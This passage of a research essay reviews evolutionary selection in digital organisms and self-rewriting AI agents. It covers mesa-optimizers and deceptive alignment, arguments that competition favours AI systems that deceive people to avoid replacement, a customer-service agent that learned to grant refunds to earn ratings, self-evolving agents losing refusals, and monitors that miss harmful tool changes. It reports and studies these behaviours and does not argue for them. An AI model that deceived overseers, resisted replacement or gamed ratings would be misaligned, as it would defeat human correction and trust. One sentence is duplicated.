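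The researchers concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), two of whom worked on the earlier study, disagree in *BFF*. They built a detector that recognises a single replicator before it spreads. The soup went through about 5 million programs, on average, before producing one. Drawing whole programs at random took 29 million when all byte values were equally likely, but only 450,000 when half the bytes were instructions. Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially good way to find a replicator, though a replicator can't spread without it. When they stopped the soup from building long copied pieces out of shorter ones, replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly, but no longer took over. So the first replicators don't depend on the kind of assembly that Holland had in mind.

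Copying spreads in the soup simply because copies accumulate, but the fastest copier doesn't always win. Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, evolved 40 pairs of Avida populations, with one population in each pair mutating four times as often as the other. In 12 pairs, the main type from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. They then made the two types in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The slower type won in every pair once the rate was high enough, because mutations harmed it less.

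A simplified calculation shows why. If a type makes w copies in a given time, each copy has U mutations on average, and a share d of mutations is fatal, the number of working copies is about

$$w\,e^{-Ud}.$$

Suppose the fast type makes ten copies and 90% of its mutations are fatal, while the slow type makes six and 30% are fatal. At 0.1 mutations per copy, the fast type leaves 9.1 working copies and the slow type 5.8. At one mutation per copy, the slow type leaves more, 4.4 compared with 4.1. Wilke and Adami (2003) note that a population can raise its average fitness while its members copy themselves more slowly.

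Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", because the robust type occupies a lower but flatter fitness peak. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* warns against treating it as the opposite of survival of the fittest, since robustness is one component of fitness. The effect also has limits. In the simulation described in *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, the less robust populations won every contest but one, and the one that lost was already close to the highest mutation rate it could survive.

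### Choosing parents by their descendants

Self-rewriting agents face a similar pressure, because their offspring are edited copies and edits often break them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine favours parents whose families have solved a large share of their tasks. Suppose agent X solves six tasks out of ten. Two of its four children solve seven each, but bad edits have broken the other two, which solve none. Agent Y and its four children solve five each. X's family has solved 20 tasks out of 50 and Y's has solved 25, so Y is more likely to be the next parent, although X and its two working children each solve more tasks than any agent in Y's family.

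By this reasoning, the rule should favour code that still works after poor edits. *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy* found that digital organisms were more robust when their genes interacted less and each gene affected fewer traits. In a scaffold, this would correspond to separate modules. But the rule would also favour edits that change almost nothing.

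A different selection rule would favour different traits. When Zhang and colleagues chose which evolved agents to transfer to a new task, they judged each agent by the largest gain any of its descendants had made, giving less weight to gains that took more generations. Broken children do not lower an agent's score on this measure, so it favours quick improvement more than robustness.

These predictions follow from the formulas, but experiments so far don't test them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, when improved agents made the changes, a larger share of the new agents could still edit code. The code could have become easier to edit safely, or the agents could have become better editors. Either way, an agent can leave successful descendants without having any preference about them.

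### How an agent could acquire its own goal

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish a system's purpose, which is what someone or something optimized it to do, from its goal. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through options, such as plans, for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Their example of a system that isn't an optimizer is a bottle cap, which someone designed to keep water in a bottle but which doesn't search for ways to do so. They argue that a system that is an optimizer might have the wrong goal.

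1. Training searches for a model that scores well on a base objective, which people choose.
2. On some tasks, a model that scores well may itself be an optimizer, for example because it plans. Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, and its internal objective the mesa-objective.
3. Nobody specifies the mesa-objective. It is whatever training happened to find that gave good results.
4. Several mesa-objectives can give equally good results in training. If every door in a set of training mazes is red, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward.
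5. In a new situation the objectives can come apart. Given blue doors and red objects, the model may skilfully navigate to the red objects.

The claim that training can't separate goals that lead to the same behaviour has experimental support. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents usually still ran to the right-hand end. A simple habit of running right would explain this, so the result doesn't show that the agents used internal search. Whether training produces such search is the least certain step, and Hubinger and colleagues say the conditions for it are very poorly understood.

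They also describe a more worrying case, which they call deceptive alignment. A mesa-optimizer might understand the base objective and score well on it only as a means to some other end. It would behave like Ofria's organisms, which passed the test and then reproduced faster, but its behaviour would result from planning rather than from the deletion of every organism that failed.

### The analogy with human evolution

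Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the argument with human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies, and it produced brains that plan. Yet few people care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children. The researchers call this only "an evocative analogy" and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

One objection is that humans are a success by evolution's measure. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that human intelligence greatly increased the number of humans, when it could have led to extinction. In the discussion of *The evolution argument sucks*, a commenter replies that people have far more children than chance would produce and far fewer than they could, so whether this counts as alignment is a matter of interpretation. However, Hubinger and colleagues' argument concerns what people aim at, which a large population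 doesn't settle. Someone can have four children because they love children, without any interest in genes.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues against a related use of the analogy. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when AI systems suddenly become capable across many fields while the methods that kept them aligned stop working. People who expect it often point to how quickly human abilities outran biological evolution.

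Pope explains that speed by a bottleneck. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution changes the genes once. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Human culture let people pass some of it on. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers have no such reserve to release, because they already spend most of their computing power on training one large model. To repeat what evolution did, Pope argues, a developer would have to:

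- deliberately create an inner optimizer whose objective makes no mention of human values
- give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process
- let it run without supervision

Pope concludes that forecasts of AI progress should not use evolution as evidence at all. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from similar cases. A commenter on the post defends Pope, arguing that if two processes have entirely different causes, the outcome of one is not evidence about the outcome of the other.

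A commenter on the same post defends Pope by arguing that if two processes have entirely different causes, the outcome of one is not evidence about the outcome of the other.

Pope's explanation is a good reason not to expect AI abilities to repeat the human pattern of sudden growth. It also fits self-rewriting agents, which pass their code and notes directly to their offspring and so have no bottleneck to remove. It is a weaker objection to Hubinger and colleagues' argument, which requires only that training evaluates behaviour and that several goals produce the same behaviour. Developers do have options that evolution lacked. For instance, they can add blue doors to the training mazes if they anticipate the problem.

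### Competition between AI systems

Selection could also act on AI systems after training, as companies and armed forces adopt some and abandon others. Dan Hendrycks makes this case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. AI systems arguably meet all three, because developers build many kinds, new systems reuse the code, data or designs of old ones, and people copy the successful ones more widely.

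Hendrycks then argues that the winners will tend to be selfish in the biologist's sense: they spread at the expense of others, whatever their intentions. Competition pushes organisations to give their systems more autonomy and fewer restrictions. Systems that gain influence or avoid being replaced, by deceiving people if necessary, would become more common. Hendrycks doubts that the evolutionary pressures that lead animals to help relatives and trade favours would protect humans, because humans are not related to AI systems and may eventually have little to offer them.

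Lewontin's conditions establish that selection will happen, but not which traits it will favour. Price's equation, which Altenberg applied to genetic algorithms, implies that deception spreads only if deceptive systems leave more copies. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, and breeders made them tamer. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that AI development is closer to domestication than to blind natural selection, because people with foresight choose which systems to keep and may choose obedient ones.

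Hendrycks's case therefore depends on competition leaving the breeders little choice. It is also stronger for traits that breeders can't see, since people who select for apparent honesty may get systems that are good at deceiving them. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems that reproduced without supervision could be very dangerous. In the soup of random programs, a small example of selection without a breeder, the trait that spread was copying. Neither side has measured which traits competition favours in commercial AI systems, and both rely on argument.

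### What changes in language-model agents

In most self-rewriting agents, offspring inherit only the scaffold. The base model's weights don't change, and the model supplies most of the agent's dispositions, including its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Selection can affect those dispositions only by changing the model's input and how the surrounding code uses its output, but these changes can greatly alter the agent's behaviour.

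Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured such changes in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They let a coding agent work on ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down strategies that had helped. With those notes in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. It produced what the attacker wanted for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%, so many of the requests it no longer refused still failed. When the researchers told the agent to treat its notes as references, not rules, the refusal rate recovered to 66.9%.

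Another of their experiments is closer to evolutionary search. A program called AFlow tried different workflows for a coding agent for 20 rounds, and the researchers kept the one that scored best on programming problems. The score did not include safety, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. In the winning workflow, the model wrote three solutions and a final step picked one, favoring complete solutions. This looked harmless, but if one attempt merely simulated malicious communication and another carried it out, the final step could pick the working version.

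A simulated customer-service agent learned something more like a wrong goal. After about 50 rounds of stable behaviour, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings. As with the red doors, two things had gone together in its experience and it followed the wrong one. But this rule came from a stored record that people could read and delete, whereas a mesa-objective would be hidden in a model's weights.

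*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the effect came from the content of the notes or only from the longer prompt. The agents collected experience only from harmless tasks, and the models' weights stayed fixed. As a control, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful browser tasks each agent carried out.

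| Base model | Before | With notes from harmless tasks | With a longer prompt but no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The notes were mostly about how to get things done, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the notes made the agents more inclined to act. But part of the change came from the agents becoming more competent. In tests with household tasks, 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe cases, depending on the model, occurred mainly because the notes had fixed formatting errors that had stopped the agent from completing the task.

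*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that could update themselves with otherwise identical assistants that couldn't. The updating assistants completed more tasks, 47.2% compared with 35.7%, but also failed more safety tests. Across all 3,435 candidate tests, they failed 32% and the fixed assistants failed 24%. On a set of 720 tests, the updating assistants failed 316 and the fixed ones none, but the researchers had searched for tests that the fixed ones would pass, so the comparison across all candidates is fairer. The candidates also came from a search for failures, so they don't show how often assistants fail in normal use.

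Some of the harm was in code the agents wrote. One assistant wrote a tool that hid private information only when asked to, so any later task that used the tool without that option could leak it. Such harm is harder to catch by reading an agent's reasoning. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning caught about 90% of harmful outputs when the agents had changed their instructions or memory, but only 55% when they had changed their tools.

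Safety also declines when self-improvement retrains the model. Shao and colleagues found this decline in every model they tested that had trained on its own generated data. They gave one of these models extra safety training afterwards, which only partly reversed the decline. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports that refusal rates in three model families fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% over 500 steps of self-evolution.

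All these studies measure behaviour, and an agent can carry out a harmful request with no aim beyond finishing the task. Looking for an inner goal would require an experiment like the one with the moved coin. Researchers would evolve agents on tasks where two goals coincide, then separate the goals and see which one the agents pursue across many new situations. They could then swap the base model to find out whether the goal came from the scaffold.

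### Control against creativity

The obvious remedy is to restrict what the search may produce. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) discusses the drawbacks. People value open-ended search because it finds things they didn't anticipate, so it is hard to list in advance what it must not find. Tighter limits make the results more predictable but may remove the surprises that justified the search. The paper sets out research questions and doesn't measure this trade-off.

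In a small example from later experiments, Zhao and colleagues added records of refusals to an agent's memory. The agent then carried out fewer harmful requests but also completed fewer harmless tasks. A filter that rejected every candidate that looked bad could also block useful stepping stones, such as the harmful mutation that led to EQU in Avida.

A laboratory can reduce this conflict by applying a strict standard to the agents it releases and a looser one to those it keeps in a sealed environment as parents. But an unsafe parent can pass its tools and notes to descendants that look harmless, so the laboratory would need to test each agent anew before releasing it.
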